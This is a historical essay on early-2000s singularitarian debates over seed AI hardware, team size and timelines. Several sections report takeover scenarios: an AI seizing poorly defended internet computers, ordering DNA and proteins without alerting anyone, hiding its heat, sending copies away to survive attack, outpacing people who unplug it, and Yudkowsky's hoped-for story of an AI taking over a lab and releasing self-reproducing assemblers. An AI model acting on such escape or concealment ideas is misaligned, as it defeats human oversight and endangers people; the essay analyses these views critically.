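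A year later, Yudkowsky expected to need much less computing power. In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, asked him whether his latest forecast relied on better software or on radically new hardware. Yudkowsky replied that he no longer imagined all of humanity networking its computers to build the seed AI, because he had worked out "how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". A Beowulf network is a cluster of ordinary PCs that work together as one parallel computer, and a small organization could afford one.

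### The 200 Hz argument

One reason for the change was a new view of why the brain needs so much processing power. Neurons fire about 200 times a second at most, so in half a second the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence and must do a huge amount of work at each one. Yudkowsky argued that most of this parallel work substitutes for sequences that a faster machine could run one step at a time. He pointed out that even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power on a 200 Hz processor. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

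The argument works well for some tasks. To find one entry in a list of a million, a machine with time for only one step must check every entry at once. A faster machine can keep the list sorted and repeatedly halve it, which takes about twenty comparisons instead of a million. But finding the edges in a picture with a million points requires a calculation at every point, so the faster machine has to do as many calculations as the slower one.

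The overall saving depends on how much of the brain's work resembles the search. If a faster machine could skip 90% of that work, the other 10% would still limit the saving to a factor of ten. Saving a factor of 1,000 would require skipping at least 99.9%, and a factor of 10,000 at least 99.99%. Yudkowsky made a much weaker claim, that the brain uses its parallel power "mainly" in this way. He could have answered that a seed AI doesn't need to do everything the brain does. Vision takes up a good deal of the human cortex, and he had told the list in 1999 that an AI's natural environment was program code. But even for an AI without vision, he would have had to show that nearly all the remaining work resembled the search.

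He also did not give the figure he was reducing. In his 2002 paper he put the brain at millions to hundreds of millions of times the power of a PC. The cut would reduce that range to between a hundred and several hundred thousand PCs. A Beowulf cluster could cover the bottom of the reduced range, but certainly not the top. Other people's estimates varied just as widely. *Excerpts from The Spike*, taken from a popular book on the singularity, describes optimists who thought computers a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the mid-1990s could match a human mind. Others believed the brain processed information at the level of single cells, which would give it a million times as much power.

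In August 2001 Hixson recalled a projection by Yudkowsky, he thought from *Creating Friendly AI*, that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz. He worked out that $10,000 would buy about twice that by the end of the year. Yudkowsky answered that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example. It described a machine for developing a seed AI, and he had chosen it so that people could build the machine with the technology of the day. He denied that this was enough hardware for human equivalence. If it were, he wrote, somebody would probably have built an AI already, whatever the software problem. A hundred PCs, the bottom of the range, is only about three times as much hardware, so by this reasoning the true requirement was probably well above that.

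He thought any profitable business could already afford enough hardware to start developing an AI, and probably could have in 1995, if its programmers knew what they were doing. If they didn't, he thought they would need substantially more computing power than a human brain has. As an extreme case, he imagined the Moon made entirely of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He thought it would probably take him less than a week to get such a Moon to wake up, because he could let programs evolve on it by brute force. Hixson accepted that evolution might work, but not that size alone would be enough. He thought a big adding machine would stay an adding machine unless somebody aimed it at roughly the right goal.

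Earlier that summer, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had also written that nobody knew how much computing power it would take to build an AI, and that the answer probably depended on how smart the researchers were. A single chip then carried out about a billion operations a second, and he thought that anyone who could build an AI on one would have to be "vastly smarter than I am". With around 10^25 operations a second, or ten million billion such chips, he thought blind evolution might be enough to produce one. He added that the longer people took to develop AI, the more computing power would be available when they succeeded, and the faster the takeoff could go. Later writers use the term "hardware overhang" for existing computing power that a new AI could use at once.

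In April 2002 Leitl told the Extropians list that hardware and methods were both bottlenecks. He would think a superintelligence much more likely if everyone had a networked, desktop-sized cluster of a thousand nodes, because the hardware would at least be closer to the requirements. He thought more computing power would also help people find better methods. In his view, stupid approaches only needed more computers and didn't depend, as clever ones did, on a limited supply of clever people.

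Linksvayer (2002), a fellow list member, thought that software was by far the bigger problem. Processors had become about a thousand times faster since the mid-1980s, and he asked what new AI work another thousandfold increase would make possible. He thought the path to better hardware was very clear but the path to adequate software was quite murky. He added that even a brute-force approach needs some design to produce anything useful. Leitl's point about brute force looks better in hindsight, given the enormous computing power behind later AI, but neither of them estimated how much was needed.

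### Nanotechnology by mail order

In May 2001 Spike Jones asked on the Extropians list whether a seed AI created that year would have enough computing infrastructure for a fast singularity. Yudkowsky replied that the Internet already had enough computing power for an intelligence beyond the human level. Leitl and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, preferred to call it "poorly defended" computing power. In this scenario the AI would take over unsecured machines, whereas in the 1999 plan people would have lent it their computers.

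Yudkowsky expected the physical tools to come by courier from commercial laboratories. Some already made DNA to order, and others turned DNA into protein. The order of the bases in DNA determines the order of the amino acids in a protein, which then folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. But nobody could work out which sequence would fold into a protein that did a particular new job. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to "crack protein folding" could use these laboratories to get "drextech", his name for the atom-by-atom manufacturing that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. He estimated that this would take the AI three or four days, or one or two if it could spend millions of dollars without alerting anyone. He concluded that an AI built that year would either take off fast or have no significant effect.

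He made the same argument in *Creating Friendly AI*, which gives the time to nanotechnology as the minimum turnaround between the DNA laboratory and the protein laboratory. But he called the email version a "slightly-but-not-extremely optimistic scenario", and it requires many things to go right.

First, the Internet has to work as one computer. It had plenty of raw power, but a message between distant machines can easily take a tenth of a second, and in that time a 1 GHz chip carries out a hundred million steps. If a train of thought had to move between machines at every step, it would run at about ten steps a second, twenty times slower than a neuron. The 200 Hz argument therefore applies only to work that fits on one computer or in one closely connected cluster. Hixson, who also wanted to borrow computers over the Internet, proposed keeping the urgent and closely connected work on a central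 machine and sending out only the rest. He accepted that this would make the AI much slower, though it could tackle harder problems.

The AI also has to solve protein folding by thought. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, which people had found very hard. But the program learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and nanotechnology did not follow within days. This suggests that "cracking protein folding" was only one of the obstacles, though it is not a fair test of what a superintelligence could do, since predicting the shape of a known sequence is easier than designing a new protein for a job.

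In a May 2002 argument with Leitl about a similar design problem, Bradbury did not believe that an AI could work out in a few days how to turn raw materials into computronium. Citing Drexler, he noted that atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in 10^148 different patterns, of which the most advanced AI could explore only a tiny fraction. Leitl replied that the design needn't be optimal to be very useful, and that the physical constraints almost completely determine the solution. This is a good answer to Bradbury's point about the number of patterns, because engineers never search every arrangement of atoms either. But Leitl thought that people could do the job with the technology of 2002 after about a decade of research and development. To fit that decade into three or four days, an AI would have to work about a thousand times faster. If 1% of the decade consisted of waiting for physical processes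 that can't be hurried, the waiting alone would take five weeks.

Yudkowsky's timetable also leaves no time for a failed experiment. It covers one order of DNA and one of protein, and if the protein doesn't behave as expected, the AI has to order again. Ten such rounds, one after another, would take more than a month. An AI with a lot of money could try many designs at once. That would help if it was unsure which of several would work, but not if it needed the results of one experiment to plan the next.

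Someone or something also has to handle the proteins when they arrive. Yudkowsky dealt with this more carefully in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he worried that an AI only somewhat smarter than people might have trouble renting a laboratory without attracting attention. So he recommended that the Institute put a laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected the AI to need a couple of days from there to reach full nanotechnology, with a minimum of a couple of hours and a maximum of a couple of weeks. He added that he was not a nanotechnology expert and "could be totally off base".

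### Heat, power and unplugging

All this depends on nobody noticing the AI in time to stop it. Bradbury (2002) told the Extropians list on 14 May that this was his fundamental problem with a sharp takeoff. He argued that a fast-thinking AI has to be concentrated in one place, because signals can't travel faster than light. Light travels 30 centimetres in the billionth of a second that a 1 GHz chip takes over one step. A concentrated AI uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so people would detect it and could unplug it or destroy it with radiation. Bradbury allowed for two exceptions, both of which he called "hyperstealth". The AI might spread through all the bacteria on the planet, or take 1% of the processing time of every computer.

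He based the point about detection on a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas about self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere. Freitas had recommended that satellites watch the Earth's surface for rapidly developing hot spots. Corbin (2002) objected that Freitas had written about nanotechnology and had not discussed AI. Corbin thought an ordinary office building could already hold a great deal of computing power, with a few floors set aside for redesigning the hardware in secret. By the time anyone reacted, he argued, the AI would have had ample time to send small pieces of itself far enough away to survive an attack.

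Neither of them gave a figure for the heat, but a rough estimate can start from a PC using about 100 watts. The 200 Hz argument implies that the AI would need between a hundred and several hundred thousand PCs. A hundred would use 10 kilowatts, which nobody would notice in an office building. Several hundred thousand would use tens of megawatts and be hard to hide there. Without Yudkowsky's reduction, the AI would need between 100 megawatts and tens of gigawatts, and the upper figure is the output of many large power stations. Corbin's answer therefore works only if Yudkowsky was right about the brain, and even then only toward the lower end of the first range.

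Bradbury's second exception is close to what Yudkowsky had proposed the year before. If there were a billion computers on the Internet, a guess from *Creating Friendly AI*, 1% of their time would equal ten million PCs, and the heat would be spread over the whole world. An AI scattered like this could hide more easily than the one in the office building, but the delays between machines would make it think more slowly.

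Bradbury's other objections were about what an AI could do after it became superintelligent. He pointed out that a planet converted into computronium would have great trouble getting rid of its heat, and he imagined cooling towers 100 kilometres high. Even a very clever AI would also need time and energy to lift material out of gravity wells. He based his figure of a thousand years of gradual adaptation on limits like these. Leitl expected faster growth because the AI could start with small rocks in space, which are already scattered and easy to move. Even if Bradbury was right, his figure has little bearing on takeoff speed as the group usually meant it, because an AI could become superintelligent on existing computers and then spend centuries taking planets apart.

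A more immediate problem is that people could unplug the AI. Bradbury argued that if an AI filled all the computers it could reach, people would start switching them off, and it would have to add capacity faster than they removed it. To be safe, it would need its own power supply and factories, preferably in space. Leitl thought the technological gap between the AI and everyone else would be so large by then that resistance would hardly matter. Bradbury thought advocates of a hard takeoff still had to explain why nobody would intervene earlier. He said he would oppose the AI himself unless he could determine that its development was in his best interests.

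## Why did they think a small team could build it within years?

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky thought that writing a program capable of a fast takeoff was too much work for any single project. About a year later, he thought a private research team could do it. In between, he had worked out a more detailed theory of how to construct a mind, but had not built or tested anything.

### An industry to build a mind

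Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* on the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, describing it as a way to "spark the creation of an AI industry". In the plan, he rejected the view that a mind needs only a few simple principles and a lot of hardware or knowledge. He expected a seed AI to take a tremendous amount of original code and design, and wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He thought a project that tried to write a seed AI alone would spend all its resources on a few simple algorithms and some rudimentary tools.

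He proposed to copy the way the Web grew. A small group would design the core, volunteers would test and improve it as open-source software, and businesses would supply the content because it made them money. He wanted to sell the AI as a programming tool rather than promise that it would replace human experts, a promise that had already lost many investors money. He estimated that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would attract customers. He thought a program with a "codic cortex", or built-in sense for code, could catch mistakes that programmers miss, a skill that a self-improving AI would also need.

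The AI systems in the plan were called Aicore. Each would consist of a general core plus "domdules", or domain modules, for subjects such as chess, source code or cash flow. A module had four jobs, which Yudkowsky called represent, notice, understand and invent. A cash-flow module, for example, would need data structures for accounts and payments, and small routines to notice simple facts, such as a payment that recurs every month. It would then connect those facts to causes and goals, and design something that met a given goal. The programmer would write only the parts specific to cash flow, and the core would supply planning, prediction and causal analysis.

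Yudkowsky hoped that skills would carry over from one module to another. But he doubted that modules would combine automatically in the early versions, and thought two might work together only if the designer of one knew about the other. The plan depended heavily on how easily modules combined, because if every new module had to be fitted by hand to all the old ones, the work would grow much faster than the number of modules, and a thousand volunteers would mostly create work for one another.

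Flare was to be the programming language, with both programs and data written in XML, a text format in which labelled elements contain other elements. Anyone can attach a new element to an existing one without breaking the software that already uses it. One tool could mark a variable as a price, and another could use that mark to catch an attempt to add the price to a date. Yudkowsky called this kind of language "annotative" and thought human thinking worked in a similar way. At the time he had about half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware".

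He worked out the sequence backwards from the seed AI. In the order in which people would build them, the main stages were:

1. A simplified Flare, and a first Aicore with at least as much ability to improve itself as Lenat's EURISKO.
2. The full Flare language, and later a version with Aicore built in, so that the language had some common sense.
3. A second Aicore, whose copies around the world would share the rules of thumb they discovered. Yudkowsky worried that they might find everything interesting in the first two days.
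4. A self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen. It would translate any program into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code, and could therefore read and improve its own code.
5. A third Aicore that would learn to connect its own modules.
6. Elisson, the seed AI.

A compiler that optimizes itself soon reaches a bottleneck, because the faster version can still apply only the same tricks. Yudkowsky understood this and expected the fourth and fifth stages to produce a highly optimized program with a few new tricks, but not one that could do scientific research.

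That left most of the difficulty for the last stage, at which "we will add the spark of creativity". Yudkowsky referred readers to his earlier design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, for how to do this. He also argued that an AI that fully understood itself would be only a short step from inventing new designs, since a massive search through all possible designs would in theory find any innovation. But there are far too many possible designs to search them all, so the AI would have to know where to look, which is most of what creativity would have to mean here.

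Yudkowsky's schedule was fairly specific about the early stages. He guessed that Flare would be stable enough for AI work one to two years after he handed over the design. He thought the first Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years and be ready for businesses after about four. That left six years before his target date of 2010, and he wrote that the rest of the work should be possible in that time. He thought it pointless to schedule the later stages, so the six years were just the time left before the deadline. He also warned that all the development times were "wild guesses".

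Yudkowsky's budget was tiny for his goal. He thought $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would sustain it for at least three years, paying one developer to work on Flare and Yudkowsky to work on Aicore, at no more than $50,000 each per year. With a major sponsor, the Institute would grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought a group of that size could probably reach the singularity if it had unlimited time. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that a mind was too complex for any one project, unless he wanted the industry mainly for speed.

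### Eurisko as the precedent

The plan needed evidence that a program could usefully improve itself, and Yudkowsky relied on EURISKO, which he called "the best existing example of a seed AI". EURISKO could apply its rules of thumb, or heuristics, to one another as well as to the subject it was working on. Such a program might change the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes".

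Lenat (1983) reported EURISKO's results in eight areas. Six were set theory and number theory, programming in LISP, biological evolution, games, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and the design of naval fleets for a war game. In the other two, EURISKO worked on itself, looking for heuristics that would help it find more heuristics and for new kinds of "slots", the fields in which it recorded facts about a concept. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, EURISKO's fleets won the war game's tournament two years in a row, even though the rules changed in between.

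Yudkowsky considered an AI's performance "promising" if it did at least one thing that no human had done, because that gave it a chance of making money. EURISKO met this standard in game-playing and chip design. He thought matching EURISKO would be enough for the early stages of the plan, which helps explain why he could imagine starting with two developers. But the standard does not measure self-improvement, at which EURISKO had done much less well, as Solomonoff had noted.

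Yudkowsky also knew the program mostly secondhand. In December 1999, less than four weeks before he published the plan, he told the Extropians list that he finally had a copy of one of Lenat's main articles, which he had wanted since he was about fourteen (Yudkowsky 1999, *EURISKO article obtained*). He had never seen the source code, and hardly anyone else had, because Lenat kept it to himself and left the technical details out of his papers. White_Flame traced a copy of the code in public archives only in November 2023.

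In the same message Yudkowsky called EURISKO the record holder in seed AI since 1982, "God help us all". The record could have stood that long because nobody tried to break it or because the method had stopped working. Lenat later built Cyc, an enormous hand-made collection of common-sense knowledge that he originally intended as an assistant to EURISKO. This suggests he thought the program's rules needed far more knowledge to work on, while Yudkowsky thought they needed a better architecture. EURISKO was good evidence that one researcher could write a surprisingly inventive program, but weak evidence that such a program would keep improving.

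### From an industry to a team

In the notice he later added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary. He reduced the plan to three stages of a seed AI, which a private team would design without open-source help. He attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, which "may make it possible" to build one with fewer resources. The old plan would remain as a fallback if the problem proved harder than he expected.

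To explain this better understanding, Yudkowsky pointed readers to the May 2000 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, published less than five months after the plan. When he announced it, he described the published sections as complete but expected to extend the document considerably. *Coding a Transhuman AI* was a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together, and nobody had yet tried to build those parts, so the new estimate of the labour was no better tested than the old one.

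Yudkowsky also gave more practical reasons on the Extropians list, in reply to questions about the Institute, for thinking that AI would need a very tightly knit team, especially at the start. He wrote that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. Volunteers also want running code that does something interesting, he argued, and an AI might need a great deal of work before it did anything at all. He added that a scattered group can't easily develop a program whose parts all have to change together.

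In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said everyone on the team would need deep understanding and continuous creativity. He thought a part-time volunteer could write a part of the AI that was simple enough to separate from the rest, but only within a closed project.

These are sensible objections to open source, but they were just as true when he wrote the plan, and they don't show that a small team would be enough. If a task needs close cooperation and great insight, adding mediocre programmers won't help much, but the task may still be too big for ten brilliant ones. Yudkowsky's answer depended on the AI taking over the work partway through, so that the team would only have to build a mind good enough to do the rest itself.

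In September 2005 Michael Wilson, writing on a list for would-be seed AI developers, still preferred to have few people. He favoured a single theorist who had studied the field's past failures, and he doubted the value of a large implementation team. Justin Corwin (2005) brought the discussion to SL4.

### One choreographed thought

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an SL4 message of 5 August 2001, gives the clearest account of what the team would do first. It set out a development path for the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a document the length of a short book, which the Institute had published that May. The first milestone was for the parts to work in isolation, and the second was for them all to work together to produce "a single choreographed thought".

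"Choreographed" meant that the programmers would choose the thought and its concepts in advance, then debug the system until it produced that thought. They could not write special code to fake the result. The machinery had to be general, even if getting one thought out of it took a lot of adjustment.

After that, the work would divide into three tracks:

- **Concepts.** The programmers would write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, and later "number". They would then delete "three" and see whether the AI could form it again, at first with help and then in a simulated world where the concept was useful. Forming "number" without help would be extremely difficult.
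- **Thoughts.** A fixed thought would become a template with blanks for different concepts. With enough templates, the AI could express simple plans, at about the level of a child's first reading book. Eventually it would combine concepts as freely as people do in sentences.
- **Deliberation.** One thought would trigger another, first by arrangement and then spontaneously, until the AI could follow a train of thought.

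EURISKO-style heuristics would run in the background throughout, improving one another without deliberate thought. Yudkowsky guessed that people could teach the AI tic-tac-toe once it had real trains of thought, a few templates and some hand-written concepts for numbers. He called this guess optimistic.

All this belonged to the first of three stages, in which the AI was meant to reach general intelligence. In the second, the AI would use that intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, people would mostly teach the AI instead of programming it, and it would bring its skills, especially in design, up to human level or acquire more hardware until it reached the singularity. Yudkowsky thought the third stage would probably be the fastest.

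He thought a hard takeoff would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it was a human's equal. In this message, "hard takeoff" meant self-improvement that needed no significant human help and continued until the AI was well past human level, however long that took. To be safe, he wanted the team to assume a takeoff could begin as early as the first or second stage. He believed he knew how to build enough for a takeoff, but he didn't know how much of it was necessary. A team that left something out might therefore still get a takeoff, and he wanted the work on making the AI friendly finished before that could happen.

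The milestones were much more concrete than the plan's "spark of creativity", since anyone could check whether a program had formed the concept of three. But Yudkowsky attached no dates or staff numbers to them, and he said he had left out memory, the senses and several things that had to come before the first milestone. Rewriting one's own mind in machine code is also vastly harder than tic-tac-toe, and the message gives little idea of how long it would take to get from one to the other.

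### Goertzel's route

Goertzel also thought a fairly small group could build a thinking machine, and he had already tried. Webmind, his first company, grew to more than a hundred employees before it ran out of money in 2001. He and some of his colleagues then started again with a smaller project, Novamente.

Novamente stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links, with numbers showing how likely each item was to be true and how much attention it deserved. It deliberately combined several learning methods on the same network, including probabilistic reasoning and an evolutionary search that bred small programs. Yudkowsky wanted to know in advance how the parts of a mind would produce a thought, while Goertzel was more willing to let the system acquire its ways of thinking from experience.

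Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this on SL4 in June 2002. Goertzel (2002) expected Novamente to absorb patterns of thought by working on problems with people. Mathematicians learn which strategies suit which proofs mostly by reading proofs and asking questions, since textbooks rarely explain this, and programmers learn in a similar way. He thought Novamente could too, using its general method for learning procedures. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work. Goertzel replied that he had a fairly detailed idea.

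They also disagreed about what an AI would find easy. Yudkowsky expected it to understand source code long before human language, because it "lives right next to source code" and can experiment freely. Goertzel thought programming was harder, since it takes long chains of complicated inference, while most conversation needs broad knowledge but fairly simple thinking. Goertzel was closer to what happened. Language models wrote fluent English some years before they could write substantial programs, and they learned both from human examples.

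The dispute also mattered for takeoff speed. An AI that learns to program first could start rewriting itself while it is still far below people in other ways, whereas one that masters language first will already be quite capable when serious self-modification begins. Goertzel concluded that the gap between human level and vast superintelligence would be smaller on Yudkowsky's route, and Yudkowsky agreed. Goertzel also thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future, but said he would be happy to be wrong.

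Both designs appeared in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In his chapter, *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky divided a mind into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, much as in the milestones. By then Goertzel had a large body of code, though it was far from human-level intelligence, and Yudkowsky still had only a theory.

### "Where is the beef?"

Samantha Atkins had raised this problem on the Extropians list in January 2001, just after Yudkowsky said he had worked out how to build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary PCs. She asked where he had written this up and where the development, funding and staffing plans were. She wrote that she was hearing extravagant claims about one of the grandest projects of all time, without much substance. She also wanted evidence, and ideally peer review, for his 200 Hz argument about the brain.

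Yudkowsky answered that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, raised the money or hired anyone. He said those things took time, and that he was visibly closer to the "first line of code" than he had been two years before. He defended his use of the 200 Hz argument by saying that his job was to make a best guess from the best argument he had, whether or not anyone had reviewed it, and that Atkins was welcome to send it to a journal.

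He then listed the next steps. The Institute would get tax-exempt status, and he would make the design detailed enough for engineers to start on. The Institute would then raise money, find "highly intelligent engineers", hire them and begin. He did not say how many engineers or how much money the project would need, or how long it would take.

The answer was candid, but it largely conceded Atkins's point. Without a detailed design, nobody could estimate the labour, so there was little reason to believe that a small team would be enough.

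The Institute completed the first step within months, and Yudkowsky announced that donations were now tax-deductible. Yudkowsky (2001) also announced the formal launch of the Institute's Flare project on 24 July, with Dmitriy Myshkin as its leader. The Flare Project home page listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky. In its project overview, the Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to have the first line of code in late August. The Institute thought it would probably have to start writing the AI in Python because Flare would not be ready in time.

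Atkins disliked Flare as well. She thought XML, a format for exchanging data, was about the most crippled basis imaginable for a program as demanding as an AI. Yudkowsky replied that the existing choices were plain text and LISP, a much older language, and that programmers could use a notation similar to Python instead of typing XML. But when SL4 members compared Flare with LISP in June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) admitted in *Flare vs LISP* that the real answer was that he hadn't written Flare up yet.

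The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, without having produced a working language. Yudkowsky had called it the easiest and most conventional project in the plan, which he could hand to any competent and creative programmer. He had expected a version good enough for AI work within two years. The failure is a bad sign for the rest of the schedule, because every later step was harder. It does not show that Flare was impossible, since the Institute had turned its attention to Friendly AI, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a Wikipedia article.

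The AI project made less progress than Flare. In a guide for would-be seed AI programmers from about 2002, Yudkowsky warned that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and said the team would probably work in Java. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the Institute still needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". A year later the team had two confirmed members. By the middle of the decade, the Institute had published several long documents about seed AI but no seed AI code. According to a record of a conversation with the Institute published by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky still hoped to make the connections he needed to build a team "down the line".

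## When did they expect the singularity, and on what grounds?

Most of the dates singularitarians gave for the singularity fell between 2005 and 2030. Some were forecasts, while others were targets that the writer hoped to meet but did not necessarily expect to. Yudkowsky usually made clear which he was giving, but people who repeated his numbers often did not.

In October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) gave the Extropians list a "hoped-for timeline" in *The next 100 months* that ended on 8 January 2008. Goertzel's best-known date comes from the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". According to The New Atlantis (2009), he told a conference audience three years later that he had seven years left, and that the original ten had assumed people really tried.

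| When | Who and where | Estimate | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Vinge, NASA symposium | 2005 to 2030 | Range |
| September 1999 | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | 2020 without his own effort; he would like 2005 | Forecast and wish |
| October 1999 | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | 8 January 2008 | Hoped-for scenario |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
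| October 2000 | Leitl, Extropians list | Most likely slightly after 2020, probably before 2050 | Forecast |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | About 2008, possibly as late as 2020 | Forecast with range |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute, website | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast with range |
| October 2001 | Clemmensen, Extropians list | 2006 | Forecast |
| October 2001 | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | Peak at 2008 to 2010, under 5% at 2005 and 2020 | Probability curve |
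| January 2003 | Eder, SL4 | 2015 to 2030 | Range from a calculation |
| 2006 | Goertzel, talk | 2016, if people really tried | Conditional forecast |

The FAQ that Worley edited comes closest to a collective estimate. According to the FAQ, all Singularitarians expected the singularity between the time it was written and about 2030, and the earliest predictions of a hard takeoff were for 2005 to 2010. Most agreed that if the singularity hadn't happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it.

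### What would happen without him

In September 1999 a member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky where his figure of 2020 came from and what "CRNS" after it meant. Yudkowsky replied that it stood for "Current Rate No Singularity", and that he thought AI researchers would need until 2020 "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he wasn't running things. He said he would like to have it done by 2005.

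*The Plan to Singularity*, published four months later, explains that a CRNS date is an estimate of when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. Each date also assumes that no other technology on the list arrives first. The date for AI, for example, ignores the possibility of vastly better computers built with nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky put both AI and headbands that link a brain to a computer at 2020 on this scale, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. He called these his best guesses and admitted that he was not explaining where the numbers came from. His grounds for 2020 were therefore very weak, and seem to have been a general impression of how slowly the field was moving.

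Yudkowsky described the target of 2010 as "not the most likely date", but the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies. He added that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. When he announced the plan on the Extropians list, he made the target conditional on the work starting soon.

He once made the same distinction more bluntly, writing that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur but had a target date. He thought he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the singularity by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year. The plan's actual budget was about $100,000 a year, so even he didn't think his 2005 target was realistic with the money he was asking for.

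### The race against nanotechnology

The destructive technology he had in mind was the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Drexler had proposed. In a 1995 *Wired* article, Drexler had predicted that it would arrive in 2015. Working from this and other experts' guesses, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. His halfway point was 2012, but he had recently moved it to 2010 or earlier because of a run of reported breakthroughs and large investments.

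He expected a war to follow. He thought nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that weapons made with nanotechnology would lack them. He imagined powerful organizations rushing to develop the military uses, trying to keep everyone else out, and then using their advantage for blackmail or attack. He thought the war would probably kill most people on Earth, with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. He admitted that he found the course of events hard to picture and couldn't find a good account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage of its development.

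If nanotechnology came in 2010 and AI in 2020, civilization would have to survive ten years with nanotechnological weapons and without the superintelligence that Yudkowsky hoped would control them. He projected that if nobody intervened, the world would be destroyed. He thought preventing this required bringing AI forward by at least ten years, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010.

He chose AI over other routes to greater intelligence for the same reason. He thought uploading would have to come thirty years early to beat nanotechnology, while AI would have to come only ten years early. He also thought AI was much easier to speed up with money, and a few programmers could start work on it cheaply.

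He called this way of planning "navigation". The navigator estimates how likely each possible future is under each available action, multiplies by how good or bad that future would be, and picks the action with the highest total. His illustration has one action that leads to nanowar with 30% probability and to the singularity with 50%, and another that leads to nanowar with 20% and to the singularity with 45%. If the singularity counts as +1, nanowar as −1 and everything else as 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes the singularity less likely. (The probabilities were only examples, and he said he had never actually done the arithmetic.)

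A navigator cares about how much an action changes the probabilities, so they can reasonably choose a project whose target date they will probably miss. But a deadline is evidence only of when people need a technology, not of how hard it is to build.

The nanotechnology estimate was also much too early. There is still no general-purpose machine that builds things atom by atom, so even the 95% range was wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, treats the estimate as a clear failed prediction and quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010". Garfinkel concedes that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time but still considers the case informative, partly because Yudkowsky had thought about the subject a great deal and partly because the belief closely resembles his later view of the danger from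 AI.

Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. One idea was to design a "brute-force" seed AI, a program too inefficient for existing computers but able to run as soon as nanotechnology produced much faster ones. The singularity would then follow the first nanocomputers almost at once. He also wanted designs for survival stations in space and a record of AI research that could survive a nuclear war. He thought such a war might set humanity back ten or fifty years, after which people would face the same race again.

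### 8 January 2008

In his October 1999 scenario, Yudkowsky described what he hoped winning the race would look like. In the story, the Singularity Institute has created Planetary Computing Day, when people around the world donate their spare computing time to a charity on the eighth of each month. In July 2007 the Institute books the January 2008 date, as it does every year, and announces a test of an AI in a press release full of jargon. An opposing group, the fictional Terrahuman Foundation, complains as usual, but the press has lost interest by then.

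In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it gets past its last bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself on a large scale. By 10 it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement. By 11 a self-reproducing assembler is spreading quietly through the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the singularity happens everywhere on the planet. "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that this was how people ought to run things.

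The story's five-hour takeoff is one of the most extreme on the lists, but it isn't good evidence of what he expected. He labelled the story as a hope, and he may have picked the date to suit the thread, since a hundred months from 18 October 1999 ends in February 2008. Less than three months after posting the story, he published the plan in which he abandoned the idea of running the final program across the Internet, which was the story's central event.

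Its first entry reads "1999-2007: Nothing much happens". Bryan Moss, another list member, teased Yudkowsky for leaving out all the work he would be doing. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that no new technology would be powerful enough to disturb the world order. The happy ending therefore depends on nanotechnology staying in the laboratory until 2008, which was far from certain by his own estimates.

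### How a target became a forecast

By January 2001, Yudkowsky expected the singularity in about 2008. Jim Fehlinger, who had followed his web articles, recalled that the date had first been 2035 and then 2025, and asked what had changed. Fehlinger was pleased with the earlier date, since he would be 83 in 2035 and would still be paying off his mortgage in 2008.

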